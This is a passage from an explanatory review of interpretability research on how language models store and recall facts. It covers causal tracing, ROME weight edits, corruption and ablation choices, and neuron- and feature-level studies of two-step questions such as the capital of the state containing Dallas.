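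Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any given fact.

### Enough to bring the answer back

A large indirect effect shows that restoring a state was enough to recover some or all of the answer's probability when the subject was corrupted and the rest of the sentence was intact. The third run never removes anything from a working model, so it can't show whether the model needs the state or has a backup for it. The blocking experiment shows only that the middle MLPs were necessary for the effect of a restored state on a corrupted run.

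Nor, as the "Nobel Peace" example illustrated, does a restoration show that the model computed the fact at that point.

The averages also hide large differences between facts. When the best group of ten MLP outputs was chosen separately for each fact, restoring it brought the probability almost all the way back, to 23.6% on average. With the best single place used for every fact, the average was only 15.0%. Choosing the best of many noisy results also inflates the higher figure. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" did little. In other texts, no subject token stood out.

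### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters the MLP of one middle layer so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen subject. For example, an edit might make the model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome".

Collect the activations of all the layer's neurons at the token "Canada" into one long list, k, and put their write vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W. The MLP's output is then the product Wk, which is the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … from earlier. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is the key for looking up a subject and Wk is what the model retrieves. An edit has three steps:

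1. Find the key k\* for Canada by averaging the neurons' activations at "Canada" over texts with different random openings.
2. Find a new output v\* by optimisation. The program adjusts the MLP's output at "Canada" until the model answers "Rome", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Canada is a".
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for the key k\*.

With d = v\* − Wk\* for the required change in the output, the new matrix is

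Ŵ = W + d uᵀ / (u · k\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*.

C is a table of how strongly the neurons' activations vary together on ordinary text, which the program estimates from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + d, which is the intended output v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by d multiplied by (u · k)/(u · k\*). If that ratio is 0.03 for Norway, the output at "Norway" moves by 3% of the change made for Canada. The formula fits the new pair while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. The edit is called "rank-one" because it changes every neuron's write vector by a multiple of d.

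The edits worked well on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled to test them. In a test with 7,500 of these, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases for rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Dai and colleagues' method of rewriting knowledge neurons did much worse. With it, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, hardly more than the 22.2% without any edit.

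Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Its edits generalised best to rephrased prompts when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to the peaks found by tracing. Editing weights and restoring activations seemed to point to the same place, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood "not only where factual associations are stored, but also how".

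The weakness is in step 2, where the optimisation looks for any layer output that produces "Rome", whether or not the layer helped produce "Ottawa". A successful edit shows that some new value at this place is sufficient for a new answer. It would be evidence that the old answer came from the same place only if edits elsewhere failed, or at least worked less well where tracing finds less.

### Do the best edits follow the trace?

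In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they calculated what share of the lost probability came back when they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs. Then they used ROME to write in a false answer at that layer, and scored the edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest rise possible. If tracing shows where to edit, the facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit there.

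Edits were not more successful where tracing effects were larger. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers usually edited, and ROME could change those facts too.

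ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation for the trace to predict, and the 94.7% is probably due in large part to the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on neighbouring facts, and when they used other editing methods, another model and another set of facts.

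They also tried edits that were more like tracing. Instead of inserting a false answer, they erased the true one, strengthened it, or trained the model to give it even with noise on the subject. The last of these uses the same input and target as tracing, and its success was the most strongly related to the tracing effect. Even so, the tracing effect explained only about 3% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

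This conflicts less with Meng and colleagues' comparison than it seems to. They compared averages over many facts, and by that measure early-to-middle layers do well in both tracing and editing. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME edits work better, on average, than at other tokens.

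### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the stream carries information about a fact, while editing shows where someone can best intervene to change what the model expresses. Layers add to the stream gradually, so a strong edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They offer this as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." (Another possibility is that an edit works by a route that the model doesn't normally use.) If the questions are different, editing results neither refute nor confirm a trace.

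*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the second half of this argument with a different behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier work had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a seven-billion-weight model by how well their activations distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads had much less effect. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

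Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. At the chosen 16, the best edit was about as effective as training the whole model to be truthful, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage in a multiple-choice test. So random heads had failed in the original control because the edits made there were poor. Beating random units under one editing method is therefore weak evidence that a location is special.

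Removing the located unit is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports that this worked in a network built with a separate memory that it reads repeatedly. For each fact, the located site was the part of the memory that the network weighted most when retrieving that fact. Suppressing this site reduced recall of single facts to 16.9% on average. Recall was 100% after suppressing a wrong site and 98.8% after suppressing a random one. Ordinary language models have no such separate memory, but removal can also support the results of a causal trace. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that fill in masked words in any order rather than left to right. It found the same early site at the last subject token and the same late site at the answer, and knocking out MLPs confirmed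 that the early-to-middle layers matter at the subject.

Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) chose the seven neighbouring layers with the largest total indirect effect in each of its models. In Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning (further training to follow users' instructions). *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compared eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Given Hase and colleagues' results, comparing edits directly is a better basis for choosing a range than tracing.

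Even for one fact, the layer found by tracing can depend on the prompt's wording. Benz and colleagues traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". They conclude that tracing may be unable to place a fact in a single layer.

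### Rome, the capital of Canada

Niu and colleagues asked whether a successful ROME edit changes a fact at all. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

They repeated the test on two sets of facts about capitals, one going from country to capital and the other from capital to country. In GPT-2 XL, the edits changed the answer to the original prompt in 96% to almost 100% of cases, but the reversed statement agreed with the edit in only 24% to 25%. In the seven-billion-weight LLaMA-2, the edits always worked on the original prompt, and the reversed statement agreed in about a third of cases. Edits could also fail to carry over to synonyms. A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

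ROME fails on reversed statements because its edit alters what the layer returns for the key of "Canada". In "Ottawa is the capital of", the model has to answer before "Canada" appears, so that key never occurs, and the edit affects the output only as far as the key of "Ottawa" resembles it. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in one direction, and that changing both directions takes two edits.

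A defender can therefore say that the model recalls "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" separately, and that ROME found the first. This position is coherent, and the reversal test doesn't refute it. But the defender must then give up the claim that the layer stores the fact, if a fact stays the same when stated in reverse. Niu and colleagues prefer to say that the edit changes an association between words.

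ROME also has difficulty limiting an edit to one relation. In "Canada's capital is", the model processes "Canada" before it reaches "capital", so the key at "Canada" cannot depend on the relation. If the edit is to affect only capitals, that has to come from the new output v\* and from what later layers do with it. *Precise Localization of Memories*, a submission to a 2025 conference, reports that editing methods based on tracing often respond only to the subject and adapt poorly when the relation changes, which causes unwanted changes in other facts. Tracing is unlikely to reveal this problem, because it corrupts the subject and leaves the relation intact.

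Niu and colleagues also repeated the tracing on grammar. For the choice of a noun after "these" or a verb after "The key to the cabinets", they could not find separate early and late sites. Many traces of facts lacked this separation too.

### Noise or another landmark

An experimenter can corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding noise or by replacing the subject with "The Colosseum". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared these methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, as in Meng and colleagues' results, but the peak hardly stood out when the subject was swapped. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with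 noise as with swapped subjects.

After a swap, the sentence is still about a famous landmark, so a restored state only has to supply which one. Noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark, so a restored state may make "Paris" more likely merely by indicating that the subject is a place. This can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained when Zhang and Nanda measured the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", which wouldn't change if the state raised the logits of all cities equally.

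Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also puts the model in states it never encountered in training. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to. These heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name, but with noise on the second "John" they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that guide where these heads attend. This recovered the whole difference in logits after a swap of names, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information they meant to remove. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. They don't dismiss results obtained with noise, but they recommend swapping where a suitable pair of texts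 exists.

The choice of measure also affected which tokens seemed to matter. For each combination, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by difference in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last subject token thus depends partly on their use of probability. When noise was paired with the difference in logits instead, the effects at the middle tokens had the larger total. Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference in logits, partly because a probability already near zero after corruption cannot fall much further, which hides units that work against the right answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also uses the difference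 in logits. For a road in Virginia, for instance, it scores a restoration by the logit of "Virginia" minus that of a false answer, "Milan".

Restoring several layers at once sharpens the peak as well. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs one layer at a time, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared that sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured the effect on probability, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none of them does alone, as in the conjunction of two neurons, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, Meng and colleagues' MLP peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 as a group. When Zhang and Nanda restored single layers,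 they found only a weak peak, at layer 15.

### The least harmful constant

Swapping needs a matching text for every prompt, which isn't always available. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), propose a replacement that works without one. To measure how much a unit A matters for a task, they set it to the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with A = a, M).

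M is the model's normal predictions on a text, and L measures how far the predictions depart from M when A is fixed at a. The average is over the task's texts. Gradually adjusting a starting value, usually the unit's mean, gives a\*, and the loss that remains at a\* is the unit's importance.

Li and Janson made this choice because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It can delete information that later layers use, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the unit contributed. For example, giving a unit its value from a text about Italy removes the information that the question is about France, but it may also cause later layers to process the question as one about Italy. Setting a unit to zero can also insert misleading information if the unit is never near zero in normal use.

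Because a\* is the same for every text, it carries no information about the current text. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are also constants, and using a value from a randomly chosen text amounts to picking a constant at random, so none of these can beat the best constant. On the task with John and Mary, for the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 Small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of a typical unit's apparent importance under those methods therefore came from the replacement value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, includes optimal ablation among its options.

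For causal tracing, Li and Janson replaced the subject's token vectors with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They used GPT-2 XL and tested the constants on facts that they had kept out of the training. The right answer started with an average probability of 30.6%, which noise reduced to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%. They then restored attention outputs at the last position and calculated what share of the lost probability came back:

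| Attention outputs restored at the last position | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best group of five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30–34) |
| Groups centred on layers 15–23, on average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the constant instead of noise, tracing attributes more of the recovery to a few layers and almost none to the rest. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone then brought back more than 8% of the lost probability, whereas Meng and colleagues had needed to restore groups of layers to see much effect. At the subject's own tokens, restoring nine attention layers at a time after noise had a slight positive effect almost anywhere from layer 0 to layer 30, but with the constant the effects were concentrated in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30.

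The sharper result isn't necessarily more accurate, because Li and Janson trained the constant separately for each component they restored, to make the restored run as accurate as possible. Some of the increase from 20.2% to 42.6% therefore comes from the training, although the training doesn't so easily explain the drop from 7.0% to 1.7% in the middle layers. Using the constant also doesn't change what the experiment tests. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovers about two-fifths of the lost probability when the model has no information about the subject, but testing whether the model could recall the fact without those layers would require removing them from the clean run.

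## The capital of the state containing Dallas: testing an intermediate step

The experiments so far have measured how much changing a unit weakens or restores the right answer. These measurements don't show what the unit does, because a model can lose the answer "Paris" for many reasons. A more demanding test is to use a hypothesis about the unit's role to predict which wrong answer the model will give after a particular change to the unit.

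Many language models complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, even though the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Or they might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If a model takes the two steps, each part of the process should have its own characteristic error:

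| Change | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Weaken the units for Texas | The capital of another state |
| Weaken the units that call for a capital | "Texas", or something else that isn't a state capital |
| Replace the units' values for Texas with those for California | "Sacramento" |

A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the prediction is more exact. Suppose the model stops answering "Austin" 95% of the time when an intervention changes a genuine Texas step, and 90% of the time when an intervention merely damages the model. Losing "Austin" is then only weak evidence that the step is genuine. But replacing a genuine Texas step with California might make the model answer "Sacramento" 80% of the time, while a damaged model that names a state capital at random would give that answer about one time in 50. "Sacramento" is then 40 times as likely if the step is genuine. "The capital of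 another state" is a weaker prediction because any of 49 answers would satisfy it.

### Moving an MLP output from Poland to China

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied the step from a place to its capital. They gave GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, one example question with its answer and then "What is the capital of Poland?". They applied the final matrix to the stream after each layer. "Poland" ranked first from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" ranked first after the MLP at layer 19 added its output.

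That output might be a vector for "Warsaw", or it might be something more general that turns a country into its capital. To find out, Merullo and colleagues moved it into texts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with the vector from the Poland question, the model answered "Beijing", whereas a vector for "Warsaw" should have produced "Warsaw".

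The effect was real but patchy. The right capital rose, on average, from about tenth place to third, and it came first for 21.3% of countries. For about 37% of countries, the intervention had no real effect. Sometimes the model named the wrong capital, such as Vienna for Armenia. Replacing the output of a single MLP raised the right capital but not to first place, and in the larger model GPT-J the effect on capitals was only weakly positive. (A different vector did work in GPT-J, at least in the examples given in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). With it, the model continued "When you think of Egypt, you think of" with "Cairo".)

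One vector can produce a different capital for each country because the stream already gives that country's capital a higher logit than other capitals. If we ignore the rescaling step and the later attention layers, adding a vector to the stream changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the stream already contains. Suppose that the stream in the nonsense text gives "China" a logit of 12, "Beijing" 8 and "Warsaw" 3, and that the vector adds 6 to "Beijing", 7 to "Warsaw" and nothing to "China". "Beijing" then has 14, "China" 12 and "Warsaw" 10. The vector raises "Warsaw" more than "Beijing", but "Beijing" still ranks higher because it started 5 ahead.

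On this account, the vector helps answer questions about capitals by raising the scores of capitals as a group, but it doesn't store the answers. The information that Beijing belongs with China would come from elsewhere. It can't have come from the last six MLPs, because the experimenters had fixed their outputs.

### Recalling a capital and copying one

If these late MLPs help the model recall capitals, they should matter less when the capital is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues compared the usual question with one preceded by "The capital of Poland is Warsaw." With that sentence added, "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16, and "Poland" no longer ranked first at any stage.

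They then removed MLPs from the top layer downwards. In all six models they tested, accuracy fell much sooner when the model had to recall the capital than when it could copy it. They give exact figures for a similar pair of tasks, copying a colour from the prompt ("brown") and capitalising it ("Brown"). Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, lowered its accuracy by 17 points on copying and by 73 points on capitalising, to 1%.

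The comparison shows that the removal did not simply ruin the model. But copying is also easier, as Merullo and colleagues point out for capitals, so some of the difference may come from larger starting margins rather than a division of labour.

A prompt with a false capital would make a better test. Pavlick (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, describes telling models "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking for Poland's capital. Larger models were more likely to answer from memory, at first mainly for countries that appear most often in their training data. If late MLPs are used for recall and not for copying, removing them should change the answer from "Warsaw" to "London". We would have no reason to expect that particular error if removing them only damaged the model in a general way.

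### California in place of Texas

In the Dallas question, the model also has to supply the state. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They worked with *features* instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at once. Each neuron in this second network is a feature, and researchers label it by reading texts that activate it.

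*Circuit Tracing*, which sets out the method, calls the result a "replacement model". It only approximates the original model, because the trained network doesn't reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly and doesn't replace the attention layers. The method instead takes the attention patterns from the original model's run as given. A diagram of how the features influence one another is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, which Lindsey and colleagues tested by changing groups of features in Claude itself.

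They inhibited each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals in general but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

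Next they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then ran the Dallas sentence again, inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The answer "Sacramento" is the best evidence for the intermediate step. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not explain it. If the California features merely promoted words connected with California, "Los Angeles" would have been a natural answer too. More likely, the model combined California with the request for a capital, which the experimenters had not changed.

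Claude's usual answer may not depend entirely on Texas, because Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a "shortcut" that works alongside the two steps. Setting features to negative values does more than remove them. It pushes the model away from Texas, which could overwhelm a shortcut that would have been enough to produce the answer by itself.

Lindsey and colleagues could also adjust the strength of the intervention. They had to turn up the features more for places that are not US states to change the answer, which they take as a sign that such features fit less naturally into this circuit. Being able to adjust the strength matters less when the prediction is one particular word, because there is no reason to expect that turning up the wrong features would produce the right city.

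Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results. But they chose the Dallas sentence as an example of success, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

A later study, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 two-step questions about capitals. The intermediate place was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. A language model sorted the features into groups and found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of the questions. Setting this group to zero made the right answer less likely and doubling it made the right answer more likely, even on questions that Gemma had initially got wrong.

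Those two strengths were the same for every question, but the results concern only the right answer. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo made 45,596 swaps like the Texas-for-California one in the same model. The labelled groups steered the model's answers as predicted in all four factual domains they tested.

### Scoring every neuron at once

Unlike features, which belong to a trained approximation of the model, neurons are parts of the model itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Dallas study on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of the same form.

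The model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and silencing each one separately would take one run per neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used a score called relevance patching (RelP). *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an approximation to activation patching that takes little computation. The program runs the model normally, then works backwards from the output and divides the output's value among the neurons that contributed to it.

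This would be easy in a network that only added numbers and multiplied them by constants. Wherever the real network does something more complicated, RelP fixes the multiplier at the value it had on this text. For example, if an attention head gave "Dallas" 40% of its attention, RelP treats the 40% as a constant. A neuron's score is its activation times the amount that each unit of activation changes the simplified network's output.

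Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP scores with the results of real patching on sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, versus 0.006 for a score based on the ordinary gradient. But RelP freezes the attention patterns, so its scores omit any effect a neuron has by changing where later heads attend.

Arora and colleagues also applied the score to the sum of the five highest logits, not to the margin. If "Austin" and "Texas" are both among the five, a neuron that raises both equally can score highly without helping the model choose between them. A neuron that raises "Austin" by 2 and lowers "Texas" by 2 adds 4 to the margin between them but scores zero.

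### Twenty-three neurons chosen by hand

On the Dallas question, the search found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number they chose between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

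The six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but some of it comes from their selection of neurons. They already knew the categories, and they set aside more than nine-tenths of the neurons that the search found. They had also excluded 12 neurons active on every task. The chosen neurons fit their labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

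The 23 neurons may well do what their labels suggest, but we can't tell from this selection what the other 234 contribute, or whether someone with a different explanation in mind could have found 23 neurons to fit it. A different scoring method might also have given different neurons to choose from, since the circuits that such methods find often overlap little.

Being free to choose the strength of an intervention makes it easier to change the answer. Suppose the margin is 4 and a group of neurons contributes 1 of it. Removing the group leaves a margin of 3, so the answer stays the same. Multiplying the group's activations by −4 lowers the margin by 5, to −1, so the answer changes. The group's original contribution is the same in both cases, and it isn't necessary for the original answer. Trying several strengths and selecting one also gives the experimenter several chances to get an answer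 that fits the label, especially when the prediction is as broad as "the capital of another state". Running the same search on random groups of neurons would show how often that happens by chance.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, removed most of this freedom. For the same model and question, a program grouped neurons that respond to the same words of the prompt and have similar effects on the output. The researchers still chose the number of groups, 64, but they set each group to zero instead of searching for an intervention strength. "Austin" initially had a probability of 96.5%, and zeroing most of the groups had little effect.

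Removing one group, which a language model had labelled as concerning the first token of a capital city, changed the top answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Without the request for a capital, the model answered with the intermediate step, as the two-step hypothesis predicts. The group was therefore necessary for "Austin" in this setting, where the rest of the network could respond to the change.

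Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state, so its rise also fits the hypothesis. But "Austin" was still the top answer, so the group was important but not necessary, as one would expect if the model also had a shortcut or other neurons for Texas.

### One neuron and fifty questions

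The most informative neuron experiment changed a single neuron, L23/N8079 (number 8079 in layer 23), which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. On most of the questions, changing this one neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

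The choice of neuron and the strength of the intervention are less of a concern here. The same neuron was changed for every question, and its multiplier never went below zero, so the intervention never reversed its contribution. The wrong answer was also what we would expect from weakening a unit that promotes capitals as answers. This is good evidence that L23/N8079 plays a part in outputting a capital.

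This result is not evidence that the neuron stores a fact such as Austin being the capital of Texas. A neuron that stored that fact should affect only questions about Texas, but this one affected most of the 50 questions. It also has only one write vector. Like the vector that Merullo and colleagues moved from Poland to China, it can make capitals more likely than other words, but something else has to make Austin more likely than Sacramento.

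These questions also cannot show that the neuron's effect is limited to capitals, because they all ask for one. A neuron that promoted the final answer to any two-step question over the intermediate answer would give the same result. Asking for the governor or the largest city of the state containing Dallas would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Arora and colleagues also take the switch to the state as evidence that the model works out capitals from states internally. The result does not establish this, because the question contains the phrase "the state containing Dallas". A model could work out "Texas" from that phrase and also get "Austin" from a direct link with Dallas. Weakening the preference for capitals would then bring "Texas" to the top, even though the model never used it to find "Austin".

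Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group doesn't show whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because the group's label covers both places and zeroing it could disrupt either a route through Texas or a direct route from Dallas to the answer. The swap in Claude is better evidence, since the answer changed to the new state's capital while the city in the text stayed the same. A similar test in Llama would set the Texas neurons to their values from the question about Oakland, leave the Dallas neurons unchanged, and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento".

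## Single neurons that respond to one city or person

The "say a capital" neuron in Llama affected questions about dozens of cities, and the group labelled "Dallas Texas" covered two places. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that each respond to only one city, person or film. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They searched seven models and got their clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and over half a million MLP neurons. They claim that for many names in that model, a single neuron is necessary and sufficient for recalling facts.

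### Choosing a neuron without changing it

To find the neuron for Barack Obama, Yona and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons always have larger activations than others, so they rescaled each activation a by that neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts. Leaving out a tiny constant,

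z = (a − μ) / σ, and score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

The mean and standard deviation in the score are taken over the phrases about Obama. A neuron whose z averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 scores only 20. The highest score therefore goes to a neuron whose activation is both unusual and steady. For Obama this was neuron 10941 in layer 2, and for Paris it was neuron 231 in layer 1. Yona and colleagues repeated the search for 200 well-known names, and 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. (The two BERT neurons for Ireland's capital were near the other end of the network.)

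This score doesn't depend on the effect of changing the neuron, so the later tests are fairer than they were for Dai and colleagues' neurons, whose selection already reflected the effect of zeroing them. Here the prediction that changing the neuron will damage recall can fail, and it did for 69 of the 200 neurons.

Although the list of phrases covers 100 attributes, Yona and colleagues report using only two prompts per name, which they acknowledge can make the search's results unstable. If a neuron's z is 3.00 on one prompt and 3.02 on the other, its standard deviation is 0.01 and its score is over 900. Among half a million neurons, some such coincidences are likely. But they can't explain most of the choices, because a neuron chosen by luck would be unlikely to come first again under other conditions. In a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, the search chose the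 same neuron for 190 of the 200 names. It also chose the same neuron for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", and for "Paris" written in several scripts.

### Multiplying by −3

To test necessity, Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. Recall about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. These scores are based on the log-probability of the right answer, not the share of questions answered correctly. The scale sets normal recall at 1 and uses the result for unfamiliar names as its other reference point. For example, suppose an unfamiliar name scores 0, and the right answer has a probability of 50% with Obama's name and 1% with the unfamiliar name. A score of 0.123 then corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%, only slightly higher than for the unfamiliar name.

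Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the same kind of test. To pass, a neuron had to be in an early layer, and reversing it had to cause a substantial loss for its own name without making the model's output collapse. The neurons for Dublin, Dallas and Texas passed, but those for Berlin, China and George Washington did not.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 replaces its usual contribution to the stream, av (its activation times its write vector), with −3av. This reverses the contribution and moves the stream four times as far as removing the neuron would. Suppose four neurons each add one unit of the same "Obama" signal. Setting one of them to zero leaves three units, which may be enough. Multiplying it by −3 leaves 3 − 3 = 0, because it now cancels the other three, so the neuron appears to have supplied the whole signal when it supplied a quarter of it.

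Setting the multiplier to 0 removes the neuron's contribution, so recall at that point shows whether the model needs the neuron. Yona and colleagues plotted recall as the multiplier fell from 1 to −3 in 20 steps, but they state numbers only for the two ends. If recall is still close to 1 when the multiplier reaches 0, the model can do without the neuron, but if recall has already collapsed by then, the neuron is necessary in the ordinary sense. The value of 0.123 shows only that the model cannot recall much about Obama when the neuron is reversed. Likewise, 131 is the number of neurons that can block recall when reversed, not the number the model needs.

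The comparison with Trump is also weak evidence of what the Obama neuron contributes to recall. If the neuron is nearly inactive on texts about Trump, multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing there, so recall about Trump could hardly have fallen. The comparison confirms only that the neuron fires selectively. A stronger test would add the same vector, −3av, to the residual stream at the word "Trump". If recall about Trump then collapsed too, the vector would be harmful to recall in general, and we could learn little from the loss for Obama about what the neuron normally contributes.

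### Answering questions about X

For the sufficiency test, Yona and colleagues took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with X. At the position of X, they first set the whole hidden state to its average over many entities. Then they set one neuron to

m + α(v − m),

where m is the neuron's value in the average state, v is now its value when the real name is present, and α is the strength of the intervention. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five.

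| Condition | Correct answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right neuron | 63.3% |

The control with the wrong neuron is a good one. Setting the four next-best neurons along with the best one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

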